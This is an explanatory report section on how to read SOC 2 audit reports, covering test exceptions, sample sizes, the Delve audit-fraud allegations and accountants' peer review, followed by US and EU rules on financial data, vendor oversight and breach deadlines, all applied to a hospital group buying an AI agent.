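The AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories. There are 61 criteria in all, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secureframe.

| Category | What the controls should achieve | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect data and systems from unauthorised access, disclosure and damage | 33 |
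| Availability | Keep the system available for use as promised | 3 |
| Processing integrity | Make processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | 5 |
| Confidentiality | Protect information designated as confidential, from collection to disposal | 2 |
| Privacy | Handle personal information as promised, including notice, consent and access | 18 |

Security is the only compulsory category, because a report on any category must also cover the 33 "common criteria", which are the security criteria. The vendor decides whether to add other categories. QuesTek's reports cover only security, ContractPod's adds availability and confidentiality, and Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers all five categories.

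For the hospital group, confidentiality is probably the most useful addition, because it covers referral letters until the vendor disposes of them. A missing privacy category is less worrying than it sounds, because some privacy criteria concern a company's direct dealings with individuals. The AICPA accepts that a criterion about collecting personal information doesn't apply to a company that never collects it directly from individuals, and the agent vendor gets its patient data from the hospital. The availability category sets no minimum level of performance, so it is weaker than its name suggests. Processing integrity seems closest to testing whether the agent gets things right, but it is much less clear how far it covers a language model's answers.

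### One control from criterion to result

The criteria are broad, and each company writes its own controls to meet them. Criterion CC6.2, for example, requires a company to remove users' credentials "when user access is no longer authorized", but sets no deadline for doing so. This matters to the hospital group because a former employee of the agent vendor with a working login could still read patients' letters.

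The AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion, which describe what good controls tend to include. Those under CC6.2 include a process for removing a person's access when they no longer need it and a periodic review of who has access. The version of the criteria now in force is the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). The 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria. In October 2026, the AICPA proposed a rewrite that would take effect at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

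The accounting firm Baker Tilly notes that a company's controls need not address every one of the 2022 points of focus, and the AICPA's own text supports this. The auditor decides whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* therefore overstates the points' force when it describes them as introducing "new control requirements", including immediate access restrictions for remote staff whose employment ends.

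QuesTek chose a strict control for CC6.2, which required it to remove terminated employees' access to its infrastructure and code review tools within one business day. The auditor, Insight Assurance, inspected the termination tickets for a sample of four former employees and found that QuesTek had missed the deadline for two of them. It recorded this as an exception, meaning that a tested control did not work as described.

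QuesTek's management responded that the removals were delayed because one IT employee had left before a replacement arrived. It said human resources would send the form directly to the company's outside IT provider whenever the IT employee was unavailable. The explanation is plausible and the remedy is sensible, but Insight Assurance examined neither and expressed no opinion on them.

ContractPod's looser control on the same subject requires only that the company revoke access "as a component of the termination process". The auditor found no exceptions, although one of the two tests listed for the control is about hiring, apparently because of a copying mistake. If QuesTek had worded its control this way, its two late removals might not have counted as exceptions. A clean result can therefore mean that a company did well or that it promised little, and a buyer has to read the control's wording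 to tell which.

### Reading the opinion and the exceptions

A Type 2 report usually runs to more than a hundred pages. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) has four parts: management's assertion, the system description, the auditor's report, and the tests with their results. Many companies add a fifth for management's responses to exceptions. The opinion is at the end of the auditor's report, and it takes one of four forms:

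- An unqualified opinion means that, in all material respects, the description is fair and the controls were suitably designed and worked.
- A qualified opinion means the same except for a problem that the auditor identifies.
- An adverse opinion means that the problems are so serious and widespread that the auditor rejects management's assertion.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion. The AICPA's guide for auditors includes a model disclaimer for this situation, AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

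QuesTek received an unqualified opinion despite the late removals and other exceptions. One of six high-risk systems had password settings that did not meet company policy. More seriously, QuesTek missed its own deadlines for fixing 917 of 932 high-severity software vulnerabilities and 45 of 46 critical ones. Management said its previous IT provider had failed to supply monthly reports and then closed down.

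An auditor can give an unqualified opinion despite exceptions, because the opinion covers whether the controls together met the criteria, and one control can make up for another. Insight Assurance didn't explain in its opinion how it weighed these failures. A hospital group would have good reason to worry about a supplier that fixed 98% of its serious known flaws late, but it would learn about the delays only by reading the test results.

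When the event that would trigger a control never happened during the audit period, the auditor writes "No testing performed", which doesn't count as an exception. QuesTek had no customer data to dispose of in those twelve months, so the auditor could read its disposal policy but not test whether disposal worked. Likewise, if no customer left the agent vendor during its audit period, a clean report may contain no evidence that the vendor can return or destroy PHI at the end of a contract.

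The dates need checking too. QuesTek's period ended on 28 February 2026, but the auditor signed the report 103 days later, on 11 June. ContractPod's auditor signed a week after the period ended. A vendor usually covers the time since the end of the period with a bridge letter, in which management states that the controls have not changed materially or lists the changes. The auditor does not test this letter. Bridge letters commonly cover about three months, so one that covers nine is a reason to ask when the next report is due.

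### How much a sample can show

Auditors rarely check every case. Suppose the agent vendor's control over leavers fails 5% of the time, so that one former employee in 20 keeps access for too long. The chance that one randomly chosen leaver shows no failure is 0.95. The chance that 25 of them all show no failure is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

If a control fails for one in 20 people who leave a company, an auditor who checks 25 of them would find no failures about 28% of the time.

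The same reasoning shows what a clean sample of 25 can rule out. Let *p* be the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

At 95% confidence, the clean sample rules out only failure rates above about 11%. The auditor would need 59 cases without a failure to rule out rates above 5%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

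These figures assume a random sample from a large number of cases. If the vendor had only 30 leavers in the year, checking 25 of them would leave only five unchecked. Very small samples are hard to interpret even when they show a problem. If QuesTek's four leavers were a random sample from a large group, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 7% to 93%.

The auditor uses judgment to set the sample size, based on how often the control operates and how much depends on it. Reports tend to leave the size out, so buyers often can't repeat the calculation. For example, ContractPod's auditor refers only to "a sample of terminated employees". The hospital group can ask the vendor for the sample size.

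Some tests don't use sampling. For example, Insight Assurance inspected all of QuesTek's security incident tickets and checked encryption by inspecting the settings. A correct setting is good evidence for the day of the inspection. For the rest of the period, the buyer relies on the company's controls over who can change the setting.

For these reasons, auditors give "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Both QuesTek's and ContractPod's auditors warn that people make mistakes and can get around controls. They also warn against applying their conclusions to the future, because conditions change and compliance may deteriorate.

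### Suppliers and customers outside the audit

Every SOC 2 report covers a named system, and management defines that system's boundary in its description. A vendor with several products may have a report on only one of them. The report also doesn't cover tools added after the audit period. If the period ended in February and the agent vendor added the billing tool in May, the auditor never tested any controls over that tool.

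The boundary also determines how the report treats subservice organisations, the suppliers whose controls the vendor depends on. According to the U.S. Department of Labor comparison, management can choose between two methods. The inclusive method includes the supplier's controls in the description and the audit, while the carve-out method excludes them from both. Carve-outs are the practical choice when the supplier is a big cloud company, which is unlikely to open its data centres to every customer's auditor.

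QuesTek's report excludes ("carves out") Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which host its software. It lists the types of control QuesTek assumes they have, such as physical security at the data centres, but not their actual controls, which Insight Assurance did not evaluate. The opinion that QuesTek's controls achieved its commitments therefore depends on the hosts' controls also working. A buyer who wants evidence about the hosts needs the hosts' own SOC 2 reports. Insight Assurance did test whether QuesTek reviewed its critical suppliers' compliance reports every year, and found no exceptions.

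AI suppliers may be harder to find in a report. ContractPod lists OpenAI and Anthropic in its software table as providers of "Large Language Model Services", but names only Azure as a subservice organisation. The controls it assumes at Azure concern data centres and backups. It lists no controls that it expects at OpenAI or Anthropic, although its customers' contracts are the kind of text a language model would process. The table doesn't show whether ContractPod reaches OpenAI's models directly or through Azure, which also offers them. The report covers the year to September 2024, so the arrangement may have changed, but a buyer of any AI product should check whether the supplier's report leaves out the controls expected at AI companies.

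The opinion also depends on customers operating the controls that the vendor assumes they do, called complementary user entity controls. QuesTek lists four, including that customers properly grant and remove their own users' access. ContractPod lists nine. It expects customers to report compromised accounts immediately, including accounts used for integrations, and to review the system's input and output "for completeness and accuracy". For an AI product, that review requirement leaves much of the work of catching wrong answers to the customer. A hospital that cut its clerical staff because it bought an agent may have nobody left to do that work.

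### What a report on the hospital group's agent would cover

Suppose the agent vendor has a twelve-month Type 2 report on security and confidentiality, with an unqualified opinion. The report would probably cover the parts of the agent as follows, although each vendor decides what its audit covers.

| Part of the agent | Usual position | Evidence the hospital group can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's software, database and staff | Inside, if the report names this product | Test results for access, code changes and incidents |
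| Cloud host | Carved out | The host's own SOC 2 report |
| Model provider | Carved out, or only on a software list | The provider's own report and its contract terms |
| Monitoring company that stores traces | Carved out, or only on a software list | The same, plus what the vendor sends it |
| Connectors written by the vendor | Inside only if the description includes them | A written answer from the vendor |
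| Connectors written by others | Outside | Their makers' documents and the hospital's own tests |
| Email, patient records and billing systems | Outside | The hospital's own controls and its other suppliers' reports |
| Agent's permissions and approval settings | Outside, as user entity controls | The hospital's own review |

In the knee case, the referral letter arrives in the hospital's email system, outside the boundary. The audited controls apply once the vendor's software puts the letter into a prompt. They cover who at the vendor can read the prompt and how the vendor approves changes to the software. The prompt then leaves the boundary when it goes to the model provider. The payment plan takes effect in the hospital's billing system, with permissions the hospital granted. If the hospital lets the agent set up payment plans without a clerk's approval, the vendor's auditor has no reason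 to record an exception.

The agent's own login is also easy to overlook. The AICPA's points of focus refer to identifying "persons, infrastructure, and software" before they get access, so an auditor can examine both program and employee accounts in the vendor's system. But the hospital administers the agent's account in its patient records. If the hospital group stops using the agent, its own staff have to close that account, and the vendor's SOC 2 report won't show whether they did.

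## How reliable are SOC 2 reports as evidence of security?

A SOC 2 report is good evidence that a company ran the controls it describes, if the auditor tested them. A SOC 2 badge on a website doesn't show whether that testing happened. Accusations in March 2026 against Delve, a compliance software company, gave buyers a much stronger reason to check.

### The case for relying on them

Without a SOC 2 report, the hospital group would probably send the agent vendor a questionnaire, and nobody would check the vendor's answers. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside firm looks at tickets, settings and staff records before it signs the report. Professional standards require the firm to be independent of its client and bar it from doing management's job. A firm that signs without testing can lose its licence, and its client can sue it. Whether a customer who relied on the report can also sue depends on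 state law.

QuesTek's report is a good example of a SOC 2 audit working as intended. Although QuesTek was paying the auditor, the auditor recorded that the company had missed its deadlines for fixing nearly all its serious vulnerabilities. A buyer relying on a questionnaire might not have learned this, because QuesTek could have truthfully said only that it had a policy with deadlines.

Some of the security benefit of a SOC 2 audit comes from preparing for it. A young company that has never listed who can access its database has to do so, and it usually finds people who shouldn't have access. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous customer of the company Delve, says in the exposé *Delve* that doing the work properly took their firm more than 200 hours.

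### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company being audited picks and pays its auditor. If one firm records many exceptions, the company can hire a more lenient one the next year, and few of its customers would notice.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. SOC 2 has neither random assignment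 nor a central fund, though the result doesn't carry over exactly, because smoke is easier to measure again than a company's access reviews are to repeat.

Compliance platforms complicate the relationship between auditor and client. This software connects to a company's cloud accounts, collects evidence, suggests controls and often recommends an auditor. The evidence can be better than what it replaces, since checking a setting every day is more reliable than taking one screenshot a year. The referrals are worrying because an audit firm that gets most of its work through one platform risks more by displeasing the platform than by losing a single client. Carl Mayes, responsible for ethics and firm quality at the AICPA, says in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely too heavily on these platforms "without applying the professional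 judgment required by our standards".

RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) goes further and compares the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in compliance itself and has an interest in making its rivals look careless. Still, the public body that Congress set up after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies doesn't inspect SOC 2 work.

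Security staff seem uneasy too. In one survey, most cybersecurity managers thought fast compliance programmes were making their businesses less resilient (Fadilpašić, 2026, *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*). The survey recorded their opinions and did not measure breaches.

Buyers could correct the incentive by reading the reports, but many don't. The host of the podcast Complex Systems calls compliance regimes "intentionally viral" in *Delve into compliance theatre*, because each company that adopts one has to demand it from its suppliers. The head of a company that sells in this market writes in Corporate Compliance Insights that once a vendor hands over its report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". DeepDelver found, from the seller's side, that quite a few large customers never looked at the report, while others asked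 for the evidence behind it. If most customers only want to know whether a report exists, a careful audit costs the vendor more and wins it few extra sales.

### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company promised to use AI to make customers compliant in days. It went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, raised $32 million in July 2025 and reached a valuation of $300 million.

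In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was open to anyone on the internet. Kaushik conceded to customers that human error had made public a document containing "links to draft audit reports". He called the email's other claims false and assured them that their reports were valid. On 18 March 2026, DeepDelver published an analysis of the leaked files, alleging that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real testing.

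Of the 575 leaked files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found that 493 of those shared a particular sentence about endpoint security software. People often misreport this as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical. The shared sentence is in the system description, which management is supposed to write. Companies commonly start these descriptions from a template, so the repetition suggests laziness more than fraud.

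The evidence about the auditors' own part of the reports is more serious. DeepDelver says that some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the customer had described its system. An auditor can reuse the wording of a test, but can't know the result before seeing the evidence. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2, and all 259 gave the same reasons for not testing four controls: no customer had left, no key staff had changed roles and no security incident had occurred. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word each time.

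Coincidence is a poor explanation. Suppose each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers through the three-month audit period. If the companies are independent of one another, the chance that all 259 did so is:

0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²

That is about one in 700 billion. If the chance for each company were 99%, the combined chance would be about 7%, but that would explain only one of the four statements and not the missing word.

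These were drafts, however, and an auditor might have replaced the default text later. DeepDelver reports comparing drafts with finished reports from several companies, including Ziina and Cluely, and finding no difference except the auditor's digital signature. If that comparison is accurate, it is the strongest evidence in the post, because it rules out the most natural innocent explanation.

The post makes several other allegations, and some are easier to check than others.

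| Allegation | Basis that DeepDelver gives | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve supplied ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | Default text in Delve's forms, which the author's own company adopted | Delve's customers |
| Customers' security pages listed controls that nobody had put in place | 321 of 322 public pages listed the same 51 controls | Anyone, for the matching lists; the customer, for the controls |
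| Reports named all five SOC 2 categories but tested only security | Management's assertion, set beside the list of controls | Anyone holding the report |
| Audit firms that Delve presented as American worked mainly from India | Company registers, office addresses and messages with one firm's director | Partly, from public records |

A hospital administrator with no technical knowledge could catch the mismatch in categories within a few minutes. It also matters whether a licensed firm did the testing and took responsibility for it, while the auditor's location proves little by itself.

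DeepDelver, who is anonymous and plainly angry, admits that their own firm gave a customer false answers about its security and then kept quiet. That admission makes the account of how the product worked more believable, because it reflects badly on the author. The post is weaker on law and motive. It treats unencrypted laptops as proof that Delve should not have signed off on HIPAA, although encryption is an addressable measure under the Security Rule. It also accuses named employees of knowingly committing misconduct, sometimes based on little more than a job title or a name in a test file.

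In the post, DeepDelver doesn't condemn every report that involved Delve, either. DeepDelver found tests and conclusions that seemed specific to the client in Prescient Assurance's report for the software company Lovable, and concluded that Delve had probably misled the auditor with templated material.

### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve denies the allegations. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It has also said that it never signed an audit report, but DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the reports and others signed them. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

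Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, a move Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc. reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms. Kocalar said Delve would stay in business, and the company offered all its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests from April 2026, according to the trade site Infinity Compliance. A repeat audit is a sensible remedy if the customer picks the auditor, but the referral problem remains if Delve makes the choice.

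The affair has also reached the courts indirectly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the recruiting start-up had confirmed a major data breach that came through LiteLLM, an open-source component for connecting software to language models. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site that tracks such cases, lists five lawsuits against Mercor and describes a class action that connects the breach to Delve, which had handled compliance work for LiteLLM's maker. Even if Delve's paperwork was false, the plaintiffs would have to show that it contributed to the breach, and a genuine SOC 2 audit might well have missed the weakness too.

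The claim that the reports were fraudulent therefore remains an allegation. Delve has conceded the leak, and the departures are public, but The Tech's account from April contains no such finding by a court or regulator. DeepDelver asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look at one report because it concerned a subsidiary of a listed company, but such a request is not an official inquiry.

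Who wins may not matter much to customers further down the chain. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them. The law blog Workplace Privacy Report also treats the affair as a lesson for anyone who uses SOC 2 reports to vet vendors, whatever the outcome. If the hospital group's vendor had a worthless report, the group would still have its own duty under HIPAA to analyse the risks, and having a SOC 2 report on file would be a weak defence.

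### How accountants check one another

The profession's main safeguard is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. A firm that does SOC 2 audits normally has a review every three years. The reviewer examines the firm's quality control system and reads the working papers for a selection of engagements, including SOC work. The firm receives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. A firm with a poor rating can be required to make changes and can face more serious consequences through the state licensing boards.

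The reviewer checks whether the auditor followed the standards but doesn't retest the audited company's controls, so if someone gave the auditor convincing false evidence, the papers may still look good. A new firm's first review normally comes about 18 months after it joins the programme, and by then it could have issued hundreds of reports through a busy platform. The firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest as in the audit itself, although the programme's administrators have to approve the choice.

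Copying is especially hard to spot in this kind of review because a single templated report can look thorough until the reviewer compares it with another. The AICPA made a similar point in an alert to reviewers in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that reviewers should ask which platforms a firm uses and whether its timelines are reasonable. If the answers raise concern, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor them to each client, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it materially fails to meet professional standards.

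Five files should be enough to expose a firm that copies everything, since any two would show the copying. They are much less likely to expose a firm that does poor work only occasionally. If one report in ten were bad, a reviewer who picked five at random from a large number would pick no bad ones about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A platform could also use a language model to reword every report and remove the matching sentences. Sample sizes and timelines are harder to disguise, so the reviewers' questions about those may be more useful in the long run than comparing text.

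The AICPA's concern predates the DeepDelver post. In February 2026 its journal published the article *Promises of "Fast and Easy" Threaten SOC Credibility*, and in April it published another on the ethical risks of working with tool providers. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and contact the review leaders early with guidance on which engagements to select. Since the mid-2010s, the AICPA has also had experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

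These measures are sensible, but they work slowly and buyers see little of the process. A firm reviewed in early 2026 might not be asked the new questions until 2029. Even if a review found fault with the firm, the hospital group would not automatically learn that its own vendor's report was one of the bad ones.

### Do audited companies have fewer breaches?

HITRUST, which certifies security programmes and is well known in American healthcare, publishes the most quoted breach figures. Its 2025 *Trust Report* gives a reported breach rate of 0.59% for certified environments in 2024. This rate is a poor guide to SOC 2 because HITRUST prescribes more of its controls than SOC 2 does and checks each assessment centrally before issuing a certificate.

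The breach rate is also a weak measure of what HITRUST certification achieves. HITRUST sells the certification and counts the breaches that its customers report. The rate covers only certified environments, so it may miss an attack on another part of the same company. Most importantly, it isn't compared with the rate at similar uncertified companies. A hospital supplier that can afford a demanding certification probably also has a larger security team, and it might have had few breaches anyway.

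*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) dealt with this problem more carefully. It matched American hospitals that attested to meeting a government standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed over time in each group. The standard included some security requirements. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue into the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and fell later, possibly because staff were getting used to new systems. The study found no link between attestation and malicious acts by insiders.

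That modestly supports the idea that formal security requirements help. But the hospitals made the declarations themselves, with no accountant's opinion, and the declarations concerned a records standard rather than SOC 2. Repeating the study for SOC 2 would be difficult because no public register shows which companies had a report in a given year, what it covered or how many exceptions it contained. Companies also often buy their first report just as they start to win large customers, and having those customers makes them more attractive to attackers. The hospital group can reasonably believe that a good report lowers its risk, but it has no sound basis for estimating how much.

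### A breach that came through a supplier

An attacker can reach a company's data through a supplier that has access to it. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. An access token lets one program log in to another without a password. Google's Threat Intelligence Group said the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations. The customers that lost data included Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products.

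Salesloft, citing an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, later said the attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The later logins looked like normal Drift activity to Salesforce.

Salesloft advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials. Control over who can reach source code and stored tokens is central to the SOC 2 security category, so an auditor could have tested for this kind of failure. But Salesloft had bought Drift only in 2024, and an audit of its older product could have left Drift out. Because SOC 2 reports are shared under confidentiality agreements, the public can't tell whether an auditor missed the weakness or never examined that system. A customer with the report could have checked whether it named Drift.

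The hospital group faces a similar risk. Its agent vendor holds tokens for email, patient records and billing, and anyone who stole them could access whatever the agent can.

An auditor's opinion can also remain valid after a breach. A model provider's report normally covers the systems that run its products and process customers' prompts, but often excludes payroll and office messaging. Suppose a thief got into a provider's office systems through a supplier's software and copied its list of customer contacts. The hospital group's prompts might be safe and the auditor's opinion might still hold, but the list would help the thief write a convincing fake message from the provider.

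## Which rules apply when the data are financial?

US financial law has no single counterpart to HIPAA. HIPAA binds the hospital, the agent vendor and the model provider when they handle a patient's record, and the government can penalise any of the three. In finance, the rule depends on who holds the data. The same account number comes under one regulator at a bank, another at a stockbroker and a third at a mortgage broker. Most of the rules bind only the financial firm, which has to pass the requirements on to vendors by contract. A vendor that advertises compliance with a financial privacy law is therefore mostly describing what it will promise its customers.

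### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the closest thing to a general law on financial data. It protects nonpublic personal information, which is what a financial institution learns about people while providing them with a financial product. That includes balances, payment history and the fact that someone is a customer. Under the act, banks follow security guidelines from their own regulators, while the FTC's Safeguards Rule covers many other firms, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and debt collectors.

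The text of the Safeguards Rule is stricter than that of HIPAA's Security Rule. It requires firms to encrypt customer data in storage and in transit, and to use multi-factor authentication for anyone who logs in to a system that holds them. A firm can use an equivalent measure only if the person in charge of its security programme approves it in writing. The firm must also delete customer data within two years of last using them to serve that customer, unless it has a legal or business reason to keep them. Firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the paperwork.

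The firm must choose vendors that can protect the data, require them by contract to do so and reassess them periodically. But the rule defines a service provider as a company that serves the financial firm "directly". A mortgage broker that buys an AI agent therefore has to oversee the agent's vendor, while the company that supplies the vendor's model is covered only if the vendor's own contracts cover it. HIPAA, by contrast, also applies to a vendor's subcontractors if they handle health data.

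In one respect, the act's privacy rules do still apply once a vendor has the data. A vendor that receives customer data to perform a service may generally use them only for that service. Using them to train a model for sale to other customers would be as hard to justify as using patients' records that way.

### Stockbrokers, fund managers and New York firms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposes its version of the same duties on stockbrokers, investment funds, registered investment advisers and transfer agents through Regulation S-P. The SEC amended the regulation in 2024, and larger firms have had to comply since December 2025. Each firm now needs a written plan for responding to a breach, and its procedures must ensure that vendors protect customer data and report breaches quickly. The SEC dropped a proposal to require written contracts with vendors, but a firm would struggle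 to enforce a reporting deadline without one.

New York's Part 500 applies to companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, including banks, insurers and mortgage lenders. A health insurer in New York can be subject to both HIPAA and Part 500. Every covered company needs a vendor policy that requires minimum security practices, due diligence and periodic reassessment. Each April, its chief executive and head of security must also sign either a certification that the company complied during the previous year or an admission that it did not fully comply. Having to sign gives both of them a strong personal reason to ask what the company's vendors are doing, and HIPAA has no similar requirement.

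The department has published two letters relevant to AI agents. Its October 2024 letter on AI risks explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones. In it, the department warns that AI products tend to gather large amounts of nonpublic information in one place, and that each supplier behind them gives attackers another way in. In its October 2025 guidance on vendors, the department suggests contract terms on acceptable uses of AI and on whether the vendor may train models with the company's data. It also repeats that a company cannot delegate its compliance to a vendor.

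### Banks and their vendors

Federal bank regulators give more detailed guidance on vendors than most regulators do. The Federal Reserve, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), which insures deposits, jointly issued the current text, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, in 2023. It describes what a bank might do at each stage of a vendor relationship, from planning and due diligence to the end of the contract. A bank that uses a vendor remains as responsible for operating safely and legally as if its own staff did the work.

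In September 2026, the regulators proposed replacing this guidance with a looser version. *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the two. The proposal drops the long lists of factors to consider and gives weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. A bank could decide that a young technology company's other strengths make up for a short history or a refusal to allow site visits. It could also draw on the work of auditors, consultants or a group of banks that vet vendors together. These changes would make a SOC 2 report more useful to an AI start-up selling to banks, although the Delve affair, also in 2026, gave banks a reason to trust such reports less.

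Two parts of the proposal fit AI agents poorly. Banks may decide not to keep extensive inventories of low-risk vendors, such as those that do clerical work. An agent that sorts mail does clerical work, but it reads every customer's letters. The proposal also defines a higher-risk relationship by what could happen if it were "disrupted". If someone copies a vendor's files while its service keeps running, that may not count as a disruption, even though the bank may have broken the law.

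Neither version of the guidance is binding, but a bank that manages a vendor badly can still face action for unsafe practices or for breaking the law. The regulators will accept comments until 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance once they finish the new text.

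### The European rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial firms in the EU. It also affects US agent vendors that sell to these firms, including the European subsidiaries of American banks.

DORA specifies what the contract must contain in much more detail than any of the US rules. The contract must state where the vendor will process and store data, how the customer gets the data back if the vendor goes bankrupt, and what help the vendor gives after an incident. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the customer and its regulators also need rights to inspect and audit the vendor, and the customer needs a tested way to leave the vendor. The EU's technical standards add that a firm may use certificates and audit reports as evidence for such functions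 but should not rely on them alone over time. A SOC 2 report will therefore help an agent vendor meet a European bank's requirements, but it will not be enough on its own.

DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee technology companies that enough of the financial sector depends on. The first list of these companies, published in November 2025, included 19, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, so a bank that uses their models has to get what it needs from them by contract, either directly or through the agent vendor.

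### Who must report a breach, and when

The notice deadlines differ in length and also in what starts the clock.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | The firm tells the FTC, if unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers are involved | 30 days after discovery |
| Regulation S-P | The vendor tells the firm | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Regulation S-P | The firm tells affected customers, unless it finds that serious harm is unlikely | 30 days after becoming aware |
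| New York Part 500 | The company tells the state regulator, including about incidents at vendors | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident occurred |
| US bank incident rule | The bank tells its federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident occurred |
| US bank incident rule | The vendor tells the bank about a disruption of four hours or more | As soon as possible |
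| DORA | The firm tells its national regulator about a major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |

Suppose an agent vendor discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a stranger has copied customer files, though its service was never interrupted. A stockbroker customer must hear by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A hospital group might not hear for up to 60 days under HIPAA. The federal incident rule doesn't require the vendor to tell a bank, because that duty depends on an interruption. The bank and the hospital group can ask for the same 72-hour deadline in their contracts, since a vendor that serves stockbrokers must already be able to meet it.

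Banks also complain about how regulators notify them of breaches, because regulators hold a great deal of confidential bank data. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, reports that regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators' own systems are breached. That is twice the time they allow banks, and the promise is in an unenforceable memo.

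### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual requirement, not a law. A council founded by the big card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, writes it. The networks enforce it through contracts with banks, and the banks' own contracts bind the shops and hospitals that take cards. These contracts also set the deadlines for reporting a breach, and card networks generally expect to be told immediately.

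PCI DSS comes closer than HIPAA or SOC 2 to what buyers tend to imagine when they read "certified". The PCI Security Standards Council trains and approves Qualified Security Assessors, who test each applicable requirement and write a detailed report. The assessor and the company then both sign an Attestation of Compliance, which a customer can ask to see. Smaller companies can usually assess themselves and sign the attestation alone, so the buyer should check whether an assessor signed it. As with SOC 2, the company picks and pays its assessor.

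PCI DSS also gives companies less room to set themselves easy targets. For example, they must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release. QuesTek, the software company that fixed nearly all its serious flaws late, set its own deadlines and still received an unqualified SOC 2 opinion. Under PCI DSS, a company that fails any applicable requirement can't attest to full compliance unless it has an approved alternative control that serves the same purpose.

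Any system that stores, processes or transmits the card number is in scope, and so is any system that could affect the security of those that do. An AI agent can easily enlarge the scope by accident. If a patient emails the hospital group a card number and the agent reads the email, the number enters the prompt, is sent to the model provider and may end up in the monitoring company's traces. All three companies are then handling card data, perhaps without knowing it. If the patient included the three-digit security code, none of them may keep it once the payment has gone through, even encrypted.

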